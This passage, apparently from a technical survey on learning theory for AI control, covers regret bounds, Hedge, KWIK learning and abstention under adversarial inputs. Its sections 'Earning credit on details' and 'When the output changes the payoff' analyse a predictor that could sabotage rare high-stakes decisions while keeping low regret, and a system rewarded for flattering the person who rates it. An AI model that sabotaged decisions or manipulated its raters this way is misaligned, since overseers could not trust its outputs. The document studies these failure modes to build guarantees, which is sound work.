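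The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even for a very simple class, such as threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 1, which predict yes above some cut-off and no below it. The opponent asks about 1/2 and, whatever the learner predicts, gives the other answer. The cut-off then lies in one half of the range, and the opponent asks about the midpoint of that half. The opponent can repeat this forever, forcing a mistake each time. Yet the VC dimension of this class is 1, so learning it from i.i.d. examples is easy. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that researchers usually read Littlestone's result as a negative one for this reason.

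The difficulty comes from the order of the questions. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) shows that a learner can learn thresholds with at most two mistakes if it chooses the order. For instance, the learner can go through the numbers from lowest to highest and repeat its last answer until it is wrong.

A real thermometer has finitely many readings, so the number of mistakes is finite. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the exact number for intervals, which we used earlier to model a person's comfortable temperatures. If a thermometer shows 20 different readings, an opponent can force 7 mistakes. With 200 readings over the same range the number is 13, and with 2,000 it is 20. The VC dimension is 2 and the person's preferences are equally simple in all three cases, but a finer scale gives the opponent more temperatures to ask about.

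Even for this class, the obvious method is not always the best. In that method, the learner predicts "no" until it finds one comfortable temperature, then searches for each end of the interval by repeated halving. Daga and Ramu found that for about half of all scale sizes below 100,000, an opponent can force this learner to make one more mistake than necessary.

### Hedge and its regret bound

Few people follow any rule in a manageable class without exception. When no rule is always right, theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in the class. This literature usually calls the rules experts, and they can be anything that makes predictions, including people or whole neural networks.

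Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, gives every expert a weight and follows a randomly chosen expert in each round, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The *N* experts start with equal weights. After each round, Hedge multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. With η = √(8 ln *N* / T), the expected regret after T rounds is at most

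√((T/2) ln *N*),

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports.

The proof follows the total weight W. It starts at *N*, and it can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL\*) if that expert makes L\* errors. If Hedge has a probability *p* of being wrong in some round, then a fraction *p* of the total weight belongs to experts that are wrong, and these experts lose weight. A standard inequality shows that W shrinks at least by a factor of e^(−η*p* + η²/8). If L is the expected number of errors Hedge makes over all T rounds, then W is at most *N*e^(−ηL + η²T/8) at the end. Combining the two limits on W and taking logarithms gives

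L − L\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The value of η above makes them equal, and their sum is then √((T/2) ln *N*).

This argument holds wherever the questions come from, even if they change completely every day, so it needs no density ratio, discrepancy or λ. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, published on Arbital, Christiano calls guarantees for test data from the training distribution "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario". He prefers online guarantees because they are almost as easy to achieve and often give strong bounds for real systems.

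A regret bound compares Hedge with the best single expert over the whole sequence, so the accuracy it guarantees depends on the experts. If they all answer flood questions badly, Hedge will too, even though its regret may be zero. If one expert is good before the flood and another is good after it, neither may do well overall, so Hedge can have low regret and still do poorly.

### Where the errors may fall

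With a million rounds and 1,000 experts, the regret bound is √(500,000 × 6.9), or about 1,860 errors. This is less than 0.2% of the rounds, which would be excellent for a film recommender. But suppose 1,000 of the million rounds are high-stakes decisions. Even if the best expert makes no errors, the bound allows Hedge to get all 1,000 wrong, along with 860 ordinary ones.

A better algorithm can't close this gap in general. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) describes Hedge as minimax optimal, meaning no other algorithm has a better guarantee for the worst sequence. Real data may be far from the worst sequence, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) calls the bound pessimistic in many cases. Some other algorithms have regret that stops growing on easy data, but they lose their guarantee when an opponent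 chooses the data.

If one expert is perfect, Hedge can do much better with a higher learning rate. Shalev-Shwartz shows that η = 1/2 limits its expected errors to twice the best expert's errors plus 4 ln *N*. With 1,000 experts, one of them perfect, the limit is 28 over any number of rounds, while halving would make at most 9 errors. But if the best expert is wrong in 5,000 of the million rounds, this bound allows about 10,030 errors, compared with 6,860 for the lower learning rate.

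A good record doesn't make the remaining rounds safe either. If Hedge has made only 200 more errors than the best expert after half a million rounds, the bound still allows about 1,660 further excess errors, and these could come one after another.

### Earning credit on details

The argument in Christiano's essay applies even to a learner with zero regret. He supposes that a predictor, Predict, does at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out, and is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each correct prediction of this detail can offset a later, completely wrong prediction about an important decision. If there are more such details than important decisions, Predict can be wrong about every important decision and still match the best human overall.

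For example, suppose that the detail is whether a person will end a message with a full stop, and that human forecasters do no better than chance. Over 2,000 messages, they make about 1,000 errors and Predict makes none. Predict could then get all 1,000 high-stakes decisions wrong while the human forecasters get them all right, and the total errors would be equal. Predict's regret would be zero, so even lowering the bound from 1,860 to zero would not rule out these high-stakes errors.

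Log loss gives the same result. A human forecaster who gives each full stop a probability of one half loses one bit per message, while Predict loses almost nothing. After ten messages, Predict is ahead by about ten bits, which offsets the ten-bit loss from giving the person's real answer to one important question a probability of only 1/1,024.

Christiano calls deliberately sabotaging important decisions "a very unnatural behavior", and a predictor would have to recognize those decisions to do it. But errors can also concentrate on important decisions without any intent, because important questions are often rare and unlike earlier ones.

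### Counting only the important rounds

One response is to require low regret on the important rounds alone. If the learner knows which rounds these are, it can run a separate copy of Hedge on them. With 1,000 important rounds and 1,000 experts, the bound is √(500 × 6.9), or about 59 errors. This is much better than 1,000, but it still allows errors on about 6% of the important rounds. The rate is higher than before because the separate copy learns from only 1,000 answers. The credit argument also applies within this smaller set, since Predict can offset errors on the most important rounds by doing well on the easier ones.

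More general methods handle many overlapping sets of rounds at once. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, covers the "sleeping experts" setting, in which each expert is active only in some rounds and the learner's regret against that expert counts only those rounds. A flood expert, for example, could be active only when the question is about a flood. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) gives a regret bound of 4√(T ln *N*) for this setting, where T is the total number of rounds, including those in which an expert is inactive, and *N* is the number of experts. For a million rounds and 1,000 experts, the bound is about 10,500 errors, so it guarantees nothing about the learner's regret against an expert who is active in only 1,000 rounds.

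All these methods require identifying which questions are important before answering them. But a question that looks trivial, such as where someone keeps the spare key, may become important if there is a fire.

### Weighting errors by their stakes

The learner could instead count a high-stakes error as, say, 1,000 ordinary ones, but the regret bound then grows with the largest possible loss B. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) states a version of the Hedge bound with the terms ηTB² and (ln *N*)/η, whose sum is proportional to B under the best choice of η. When B is 1,000, our limit of 1,860 errors becomes 1.86 million units of loss, which still allows 1,860 high-stakes errors.

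We can tighten the bound because only 1,000 rounds have high stakes. If the largest possible loss in round *t* is B_t, the proof above gives a bound of √(½ ln *N* × the sum of all B_t²), provided the learner can use that sum to choose η. In our example, this is about 58,800 units, or 59 high-stakes errors, matching the separate copy of Hedge.

The regret bound can't rule out a catastrophe, however large a loss we assign to it. Suppose that only one round could end in catastrophe, with a loss of B. The sum of squares in the bound is then at least B², and with 1,000 experts the bound is at least 1.86B. It therefore allows more than one catastrophe even though only one is possible, whatever the value of B.

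Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* uses a bound of the same type to define low-stakes situations. The bound requires the system's total utility to come within a constant times ρ*k*√T of what an aligned system would achieve. ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The bound is meaningful only if ρ*k*, roughly the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

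### Comparing a predictor with its own elaborations

Christiano's solution is to compare Predict with every simple elaboration of itself, such as all the strategies that humans could carry out if they could consult it. Predict may be as good as any human, but it is much worse than it could easily be. A team that used Predict for full stops and ordinary human judgement for important decisions would make 1,000 fewer errors than Predict alone. If Predict does as well as all of these elaborations, it can't be missing such an obvious improvement.

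This works only if the regret against the elaborations is small. A regret limit of 1,860 errors would still permit the sabotage, because the team makes only 1,000 fewer errors than Predict. A limit of ten bits of log loss would be much stronger. If the team gives the right answers to important questions a probability close to 1, and does as well as Predict elsewhere, then Predict can give a right answer a probability of 1/1,024 only about once, though even one such error may be too many when the stakes are high. And if the human members of the team also misjudge an unfamiliar question, the comparison doesn't reveal Predict's error.

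Learning theory contains similar guarantees. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010) discusses modification rules, which alter the learner's own choices, and functions that select the rounds in which each rule applies. One such rule might be "swap yes and no on questions about floods". For K rules and T rounds, the regret is at most proportional to √(T ln K). With a million of each, √(T ln K) is about 3,700, so such a guarantee would again be too weak to protect 1,000 decisions.

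Christiano calls his repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". He doesn't say why, but some reasons are clear. Someone must decide which elaborations count as simple, and the guarantee covers only failures that one of them would correct. The standard of comparison also depends on Predict itself, so low regret means only that simple elaborations would not improve Predict much, and its predictions may still be poor.

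### When the output changes the payoff

So far, we have assumed that a prediction affects neither the correct answer nor how anyone scores it. This assumption often fails when a system's output reaches the person it is about. Christiano describes a game in which an agent receives an input, chooses an output *y*, and then sees a function *f* that gives the payoff for every output it could have chosen. The function might be a user's ratings, and the output may influence the user before they give those ratings.

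When *f* depends on the agent's output *y*, regret can mean two things. In the first sense, the sequence of functions *f* is fixed, and the agent must do almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class would have done on those same functions. In the second, only how *f* depends on *y* is fixed, so the comparison includes the effect that a different output would have had on the user.

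Suppose a system can give a user a blunt answer or a flattering one. In a neutral mood, the user would rate the blunt answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.5. Flattery puts the user in a good mood, which raises both ratings by 0.3. If we hold the ratings fixed, the blunt answer is always better by 0.1, so a system that always flatters has a regret of 0.1 per round. If we include the effect on the user, flattery earns 0.8 and bluntness 0.6, so a system that is always blunt has a regret of 0.2 per round. Minimizing this second kind of regret therefore gives a system an incentive to manipulate the person rating it.

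Christiano thinks the guarantee with fixed functions is usually easier to obtain and more useful for controlling AI. It is easier because the learner sees *f* after each round and can work out how every expert would have scored. By contrast, nobody sees how the user would have felt after a different answer. Christiano notes that when a learner has to try an option to find out how good it is, the regret typically grows in proportion to the number of candidates rather than to its logarithm. For 1,000 experts, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of about 7.

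But holding the loss functions fixed can completely hide an irreparable error. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) construct a sequence in which only the first action matters. If the learner starts with a certain bad action, every option has a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise, every later loss is 0. After the bad action, competitors judged on the same losses do no better than the learner, so its ordinary regret is zero. Arora and colleagues define policy regret as the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the best alternative from the start. If the learner picks the bad action first with probability one half, its expected policy regret over a million rounds is about 500,000.

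They also describe how an algorithm could exploit ordinary regret. If it finds an action after which every option does badly, it can keep its regret low by repeating that action, because it has learned "how to make its competitors look bad".

Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an opponent who makes its policy regret grow in proportion to T. They obtain better bounds when the opponent has a limited memory, so that an action affects losses for at most *m* further rounds. For a choice among a fixed set of actions, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3), so the average regret per round goes to zero. But this assumption excludes irreparable errors, because the effects of every action wear off.

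### Questions that nobody checks

An online guarantee covers only the rounds in which the learner eventually receives feedback. If these are a random sample of all the rounds, we can extend the guarantee to the rest, but the bound is weaker. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that gets feedback only in the *k* rounds in which it asks for the best action. With *T* rounds and *N* experts, its regret is at most proportional to *T*² ln *N*/*k*². For a million rounds, 1,000 experts and 10,000 queries, this expression is about 69,000, compared with 1,860 for feedback in every round. The theorem also requires at least about 2,600 queries in a million rounds, whereas Christiano's person would answer only ten.

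A regret bound for checked questions cannot be extended to unchecked ones if the two groups differ systematically. Suppose developers train a system only on questions they can answer, and two experts agree on all of these but disagree on the rest. Hedge multiplies both experts' weights by the same factor in every round, so the ratio between the weights never changes. The regret bound holds equally well for a learner that follows either expert, even if one is truthful and the other only repeats the developers' beliefs.

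Unlabelled questions can help somewhat. Christiano observes that online guarantees automatically cover learners with few labels if the comparison class contains algorithms that use unlabelled data well. For example, a learner that competes with humans must do about as well as people who study all the available material. But he distinguishes reducing the amount of feedback a learner needs from eliminating the need for it, and no online guarantee eliminates it. In *Low stakes alignment*, he describes how models generalize from questions we can evaluate to those we can't as "a core issue" that remains even when every decision is low-stakes.

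## Learners that must be right or say they do not know

A regret bound allows a learner's errors to occur anywhere, and it covers only the rounds in which the learner sees the true answer. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, by contrast, the learner may not make any errors, but it may abstain, and it sees the true answer only when it abstains. A guarantee in this model limits the number of abstentions.

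The conditions of KWIK learning suit predicting a person, because when the learner abstains, it asks the person, and nobody checks its other answers. *Reliable prediction* (GreaterWrong copy) therefore lists KWIK learning among its candidate methods.

### The rules of KWIK learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define the model as a game. The learner and an opponent both know the hypothesis class H and two small numbers, ε and δ. The opponent picks the correct rule from H. It then chooses inputs in any order, one per round, and the learner either predicts or abstains on each.

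- If the learner predicts, its output must be within ε of the correct value. It gets no feedback, and a single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
- If the learner abstains, it sees the correct value, or a noisy observation of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. For yes-or-no questions without noise, this means every prediction must be right.

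Li and colleagues developed these rules for reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices determine which data it sees. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels to the same goal by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and observes that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. If it guesses that all the weights are 1, which fits everything it has seen, it calculates that each of the other routes costs 14. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12.

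A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). But no combination of the observed stretches gives (0, 0, 1), which occurs on the top route, so the learner abstains there and the agent has a reason to try that route. A system that predicts a person can get stuck like the first agent if a wrong guess about some topic fits all the answers it has, so that it never asks about that topic.

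### A hundred experts

Suppose 100 experts each predict how a person would answer any yes-or-no question, and one of them is always right. The learner keeps a list of the experts who have been right about every answer it has seen. If everyone on the list makes the same prediction, the learner gives that answer, which must be correct because the perfect expert is on the list. If they disagree, the learner abstains, gets the person's answer and removes every expert who was wrong. Each abstention removes at least one expert and the perfect expert stays, so the learner abstains at most 99 times. In general, a learner that starts with a finite class H of experts, one of them perfect, abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

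With the same experts, the halving algorithm of the previous section would make at most 6 mistakes, but it needs the true answer whenever it is wrong. The KWIK learner needs at most 99 answers and never needs anyone to check its predictions. This difference would matter a lot in Christiano's example, where a person answers one of 100,000 questions a day. The bound assumes that each answer arrives before the next question, so the system might have to abstain on many questions while it waits. But if the person always answers a question on which the experts disagree when there is one, such questions can come up on at most 99 days, and the system would make no errors on those days or afterwards.

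The guarantee holds only if one expert is perfect. If all 100 experts are wrong about floods in the same way, the learner will predict the wrong answer. Because it gets no feedback on its predictions, it can detect that no expert is perfect only if it abstains on some other question and the answer contradicts every expert left on the list. Li and colleagues left the case where no hypothesis is correct as an open problem.

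A well-chosen hypothesis class can prevent many abstentions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars, a learner that treats each group of guests as a separate question may abstain about a million times. But there are only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that considers only these pairs abstains at most 379 times.

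Even with an infinite class, there can be a small limit on how many times the learner says it does not know. Suppose it must predict the distance from any given place to a person's home. The first true distance it is told puts the home on a circle, and the second leaves at most two possible points. The learner can already predict the distance from any place on the line through the first two places, because every place on that line is equally far from both points. A third distance, from a place off that line, identifies the home.

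### Noisy answers and linear predictors

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Suppose the learner must predict the probability that a person says yes to one particular question, with at most a δ chance of being off by more than ε. It can abstain until it has seen ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers and then predict the share that were yes. With δ at 0.01, a margin of ten percentage points requires 265 answers. A margin of one point requires about 26,500, which would take 73 years to collect at one answer a day.

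Noise also makes it harder to eliminate experts. If an expert gives a probability of 90% to yes and the person says no, the expert may still be right. With two experts, Li and colleagues' algorithm predicts the average of their probabilities if they differ by at most ε. Otherwise it abstains and adds to each expert's score the squared difference between the expert's probability and the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such abstentions, it can drop the expert with the higher score. That is about 4,560 abstentions when ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, whereas one would be enough without noise. For *k* experts, the number grows in proportion to (*k*/ε²) ln(*k*/δ). With 100 experts and the same ε and δ, this expression is about 92,000, compared with 99 abstentions without noise.

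Noise makes an even larger difference for linear predictors, such as the road costs above. Without noise, a learner abstains at most *d* times on a linear rule with *d* features, because each abstention adds an input that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, and there can be only *d* such inputs. With noise, the best bound Li and colleagues report is proportional to *d*³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. For ten features and an ε of 0.1, the limit rises from 10 to something on the order of 10 million. They knew of no general method for making a noiseless KWIK algorithm tolerate noise.

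### The price of never being wrong

Some classes that are easy for an ordinary online learner are very hard for a KWIK learner. One is the class from the previous section in which each rule outputs yes for exactly one of *n* inputs. An ordinary learner makes at most one mistake on this class, but a KWIK learner isn't allowed any. Until it has seen the input whose answer is yes, any new input could be that one, so it may have to abstain *n* − 1 times.

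This may still be the right choice, because the one exception the ordinary learner gets wrong may be the one action the person would consider a disaster.

Threshold rules can also force a KWIK learner to abstain many times. Suppose a thermometer has 2,000 readings, and a person finds every temperature up to some limit comfortable. An opponent can start with the lowest reading that could be too warm and move up one reading at a time. Each answer of "comfortable" eliminates only one possible limit, so with 2,000 possible limits the KWIK learner abstains 1,999 times, while halving makes at most 10 mistakes.

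Li and colleagues give a third example, in which the answer is yes only if every condition on an unknown list holds, as it might be when a person approves plans. With *n* possible conditions, an ordinary learner makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while the number of abstentions a KWIK learner may need grows in proportion to 2^(*n*/2). For *n* = 40, the limit on mistakes is 41, and 2^(*n*/2) is about a million.

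### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the learner make up to *k* mistakes. They prove that it then needs at most

(*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1))

abstentions. For a million hypotheses, this is 2,000 if the learner may make one mistake and 300 if it may make two, compared with 999,999 if it may make none.

If the learner may make one mistake (*k* = 1), it counts how many of the remaining rules predict yes and how many predict no. If the smaller group has at least 1,000 rules, the learner abstains. The correct answer eliminates at least 1,000 of the million rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner makes the larger group's prediction. If that prediction is wrong, only the smaller group survives, and the learner can avoid further mistakes by abstaining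 whenever the remaining rules disagree, which takes fewer than 1,000 more abstentions. If the learner may make two mistakes, the first cut-off is 10,000 rules, which allows up to 100 abstentions before the first mistake and 200 after it.

This resembles a puzzle in which someone has two eggs and must find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, the person must go up floor by floor to be safe, but having a second lets them skip many floors at a time with the first. The best solution for *n* floors takes about √(2*n*) drops, and Sayedi and colleagues show that adjusting the cut-off in the same way reduces the 2,000 abstentions to about 1,414.

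Two features of this result limit its use for high-stakes prediction. First, the learner sees the true answer in every round, even when it predicts, so someone must reveal its mistakes. Second, the bound doesn't restrict where the *k* mistakes fall. In the class with one exception, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain, but it makes that mistake on the exception.

For some classes of rules, the learner can at least control the direction of its mistakes. Suppose a person objects to any plan that contains one or more objectionable features, and there are 40 candidate features. Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm sorts them into objectionable, harmless and undecided. It predicts an objection if the plan contains an objectionable feature, and approval if all the plan's features are harmless. Otherwise, it abstains if exactly one feature is undecided and predicts an objection if two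 or more are. After an abstention, the person's response settles the undecided feature. The algorithm's only mistakes are predicting objections to plans the person approves, and each mistake shows that at least two undecided features are harmless. It therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 40 − 2M times. The standard limit without abstentions is 40 mistakes.

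This algorithm's mistakes are all false alarms, because it predicts approval only when the data prove it. If the system refers every predicted objection to the person, a false alarm is no worse than an abstention.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

The bound of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the number of hypotheses, but some classes of the same size are much easier to learn than others. Zhang and Chaudhuri found the exact trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for every class. Their extended Littlestone dimension is the smallest total of the two that a deterministic learner can guarantee if it may make at most *k* mistakes.

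A tree of questions describes the opponent's strategy, as it does for the ordinary Littlestone dimension. When the learner abstains, the opponent has no prediction to contradict, so the tree also specifies which answer the opponent gives in that case. The dimension is the largest total that the opponent can force with such a tree.

In the earlier example, a person's comfort limit is 21, 22, 23 or 24 degrees. If the learner is allowed no mistakes, the opponent can force three abstentions by asking about 22, then 23, then 24, and answering "comfortable" each time. If the learner is allowed one mistake, it can limit mistakes and abstentions to a total of two, which is also the ordinary Littlestone dimension of the class.

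The optimal algorithm predicts whenever all the remaining rules agree. If they disagree and it has no mistakes left, it abstains. If it has mistakes left, it compares predicting yes, predicting no and abstaining. For each prediction, it calculates the dimension of the rules that would remain if the prediction were wrong, with one fewer mistake permitted. For abstaining, it assumes the correct answer is the one that would leave the higher dimension. It then chooses the option with the lowest dimension.

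For any class of a million rules, Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound limits the total to 1,413 if one mistake is allowed and 181 if two are. Threshold rules reach both limits, so no other class of that size is harder.

Other classes offer no gradual trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. Suppose there are infinitely many possible questions, and a person says yes to all but at most *l* of them. A learner that may make *l* mistakes can predict yes on every question except the exceptions it has already seen, without ever abstaining. If it is allowed even one fewer mistake, an opponent can force it to abstain any number of times.

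### When no hypothesis is exactly right

The same difficulty appears as soon as the best hypothesis has an exception. Suppose H contains only one rule, and the person's answers follow it on all questions but one. Any new question might be the exception, so a learner that is allowed no mistakes must abstain on every new question. The opponent can answer each one according to the rule, so the next question could still be the exception and the learner never stops abstaining.

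Zhang and Chaudhuri prove more generally that if the person departs from the best rule on up to *l* questions and the learner is allowed fewer than *l* mistakes, the number of abstentions has no limit for some classes with a single rule. Randomizing the predictions doesn't help. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension *d*, the learner must be allowed at least *l* + *d* mistakes for abstentions to be limited.

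If there are *l* exceptions and the learner is allowed *k* mistakes, with *k* at least *l*, a finite class *H* again has a limit on the total number of mistakes and abstentions. That limit is e(*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1 − *l*)). For a million rules and three exceptions, it is about 13,600 with four permitted mistakes and 1,630 with five. With only two permitted mistakes, there may be no limit.

This is a serious problem for the goal of zero significant mistakes. If the best model of a person has about 100 exceptions a day, as in the earlier example, no fixed number of permitted mistakes would be enough, and a learner that makes no mistakes might have to keep asking forever.

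### Ordinary questions with adversarial ones mixed in

KWIK bounds are high partly because an opponent chooses every question. In practice, many questions may come from a stable mix, while an attacker or an event such as a flood adds unusual ones. In 2023, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* introduced a model of this case, motivated by medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

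Clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Before each of T rounds, an opponent decides whether to let a clean input through or inject one of its own choice, with no limit on how many it injects. The learner isn't told which inputs are clean. It must predict or abstain on each input as it arrives, whereas in the batch version it has all the test inputs in advance. One rule in H gives the correct answer to every input, including the injected ones. The model therefore allows any change in the inputs, but it doesn't cover cases where the correct answers change, such as when a person changes their mind.

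Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs, so the learner can hand every other input to the person without penalty. This makes some otherwise impossible tasks easy. For thresholds on the numbers from 0 to 1, an opponent who chooses every input can force any number of mistakes or KWIK abstentions. In the new model, a learner that predicts only when all the rules not yet ruled out agree makes no mistakes, and its expected number of counted abstentions over T rounds is at most 2 ln T, or about 28 in a million rounds.

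The proof relies on the clean inputs being equally likely to arrive in any order. After *n* clean inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off can have an answer that the others don't determine. The latest input is equally likely to be any of the *n*, so the chance that the learner abstains on it is at most 2/*n*. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap around the cut-off. Adding these chances over T rounds gives an expected total of at most roughly 2 ln T abstentions on clean inputs.

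Predicting only when all the remaining hypotheses agree doesn't work for most classes, even intervals. If the person has never said yes to a temperature, a very narrow comfortable interval could still lie around almost any new one, so the learner abstains on nearly everything. To abstain less, it has to risk some mistakes and learn from them.

### If the learner knows the clean distribution

The 2023 algorithm measures how much is still undecided by the probability that the remaining rules can label *k* fresh clean inputs in every possible way. It starts with *k* equal to the VC dimension *d*. For each new question, it calculates what this probability would become if the answer were yes and if it were no. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the answer that would leave the larger value, so a wrong prediction reduces the probability to below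 60% of its current value. Once the probability is tiny, the algorithm reduces *k* by one and continues.

The algorithm rarely abstains on clean inputs. Both values can stay high only if the new input and *k* others often form a set that the rules can label in every way, and such sets of *k* + 1 inputs are already rare by the time the algorithm works with *k*. For VC dimension *d* and *T* rounds, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* gives upper limits of *d*² ln *T* expected mistakes and 6*d* expected abstentions on clean inputs. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, these are about 1,380 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

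The paper conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with *d* rather than *d*². In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this. Their algorithm combines the probabilities for all values of *k* into one weighted sum, in which the probability for *k* inputs has weight β^*k*. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^*d*, never falls below 1, and shrinks by at least a quarter with every mistake. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

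*d* ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3),

and the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 2T/β. Setting β equal to T gives about 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions in the example with a VC dimension of 10. For a class as simple as intervals, where *d* is 2, the older mistake bound is actually lower, at 55 compared with 96.

These numbers are good for a million questions, any share of which may come from an attacker. But the attacker also chooses where the learner makes mistakes, and the bound allows all 480 mistakes to be on high-stakes questions.

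### If the learner does not know it

Few developers could specify the distribution of the ordinary questions people ask. The learner can see past inputs, but an unknown share of them is injected. For classes of VC dimension 1, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* gave limits over T rounds of 2√(T ln T) mistakes and √(T ln T) abstentions on inputs that were not injected. In a million rounds, these are about 7,430 and 3,720. The paper gave a similar result for rectangles but left open whether a comparable one holds for all classes with a finite VC dimension.

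Two papers from February 2026 addressed this question. In one, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that learners unavoidably do worse when they don't know the distribution. Even for some classes with VC dimension 1, the expected total of mistakes and abstentions on clean examples must grow at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. When the distribution is known, the total grows only as ln T.

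In their proof, the correct rule is a hidden path down a tree, where the right answer is yes on the path and no everywhere else. A million rounds can be divided into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 questions. The questions in each block cover roughly 1,000 branches from the current point on the path, only one of which continues it. The opponent picks one block at random to be the clean one, and the questions don't reveal which. If the learner abstains, the abstention has about a one in 1,000 chance of counting. If it predicts no, its expected error is of the same order, since the branch may be the right one. Either way, the expected total of errors and counted abstentions over a million questions is on the order of 1,000.

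The other February paper, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), gave the first algorithm for every class with a finite VC dimension. It assumes an oblivious opponent, which fixes its injections in advance. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the algorithm makes at most on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and *d*²T^(1−α) clean abstentions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With α at 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4). The algorithm builds a separate learner from every small set of past rounds that might be clean and combines them all, so it proves that learning is possible but is not a practical method.

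Yu and Blanchard also proved that, for some class with VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an opponent can force every learner to make either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions. The 2023 algorithm already nearly matched this lower bound for VC dimension 1, but for other classes there was a wide gap between T^α and T^(3α).

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November. Against an oblivious opponent, their algorithm makes at most on the order of T^α mistakes and *d*T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, for any α in [0, 1). They also show that for every *d* there is a class on which no learner can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor. If the learner balances the two kinds of error, their total grows as √(*d*T).

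The algorithm cannot reliably estimate the clean distribution from past inputs, because an opponent could send the same question thousands of times and make the share of undecided questions look tiny without resolving any of them. It instead adds up weights for sets of past questions that the rules could still label in every possible way if the answers to those questions were ignored. Repeated questions do not dilute this sum. In the simplest version, a new question can increase the sum by a factor of at most 1 + β, while a mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The growth of the sum therefore limits the number of mistakes, and a smaller β means fewer mistakes but more abstentions.

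The constants matter in practice. With a VC dimension of 10, a million rounds and β set to balance the two errors, the bound allows about 21,500 mistakes, or 2% of rounds. Guaranteeing fewer than one mistake would require a β so small that the bound on abstentions exceeds the number of rounds.

The lower bound shows that some of this is unavoidable. In the same example, if the learner may needlessly abstain on 31,250 questions, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies at least 0.31 expected mistakes for the hardest classes. Christiano's system would receive a million questions in ten days, and a target of 0.01 expected errors a day would allow only 0.1 over that time. These classes are artificial, and a real person may be much easier to predict, but a guarantee for all classes of this VC dimension cannot meet the target without more abstentions.

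### Reactive opponents and missing answers

An oblivious opponent is a poor model of spammers, who adapt to filters. When the distribution is unknown, the results against opponents that react to the learner cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. For linear classifiers with *p* features, Blanchard and colleagues bound the mistakes by a constant times T^α + *p*⁵ ln⁵ T. With just two features and a million rounds, the second term is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is not useful until T is much larger. Researchers do not yet know whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a comparable guarantee against reactive opponents. The algorithms' running times also typically grow exponentially with *d*.

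These results are also hard to apply to a model of a person because of the feedback they assume. The basic injection model reveals the correct answer in every round. This is reasonable in one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, where a computer guesses which way a program will branch and finds out a moment later. They also prove nearly the same trade-off, against an oblivious opponent, when the learner sees the answer only in rounds where it predicts. But a system that saves a person's time gets the opposite feedback, as in KWIK learning. It sees the correct answer when it abstains and asks, and gets no feedback when it predicts. The algorithms for the injection model learn from their mistakes, which this system would not detect.

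## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs with the help of unlabelled test data

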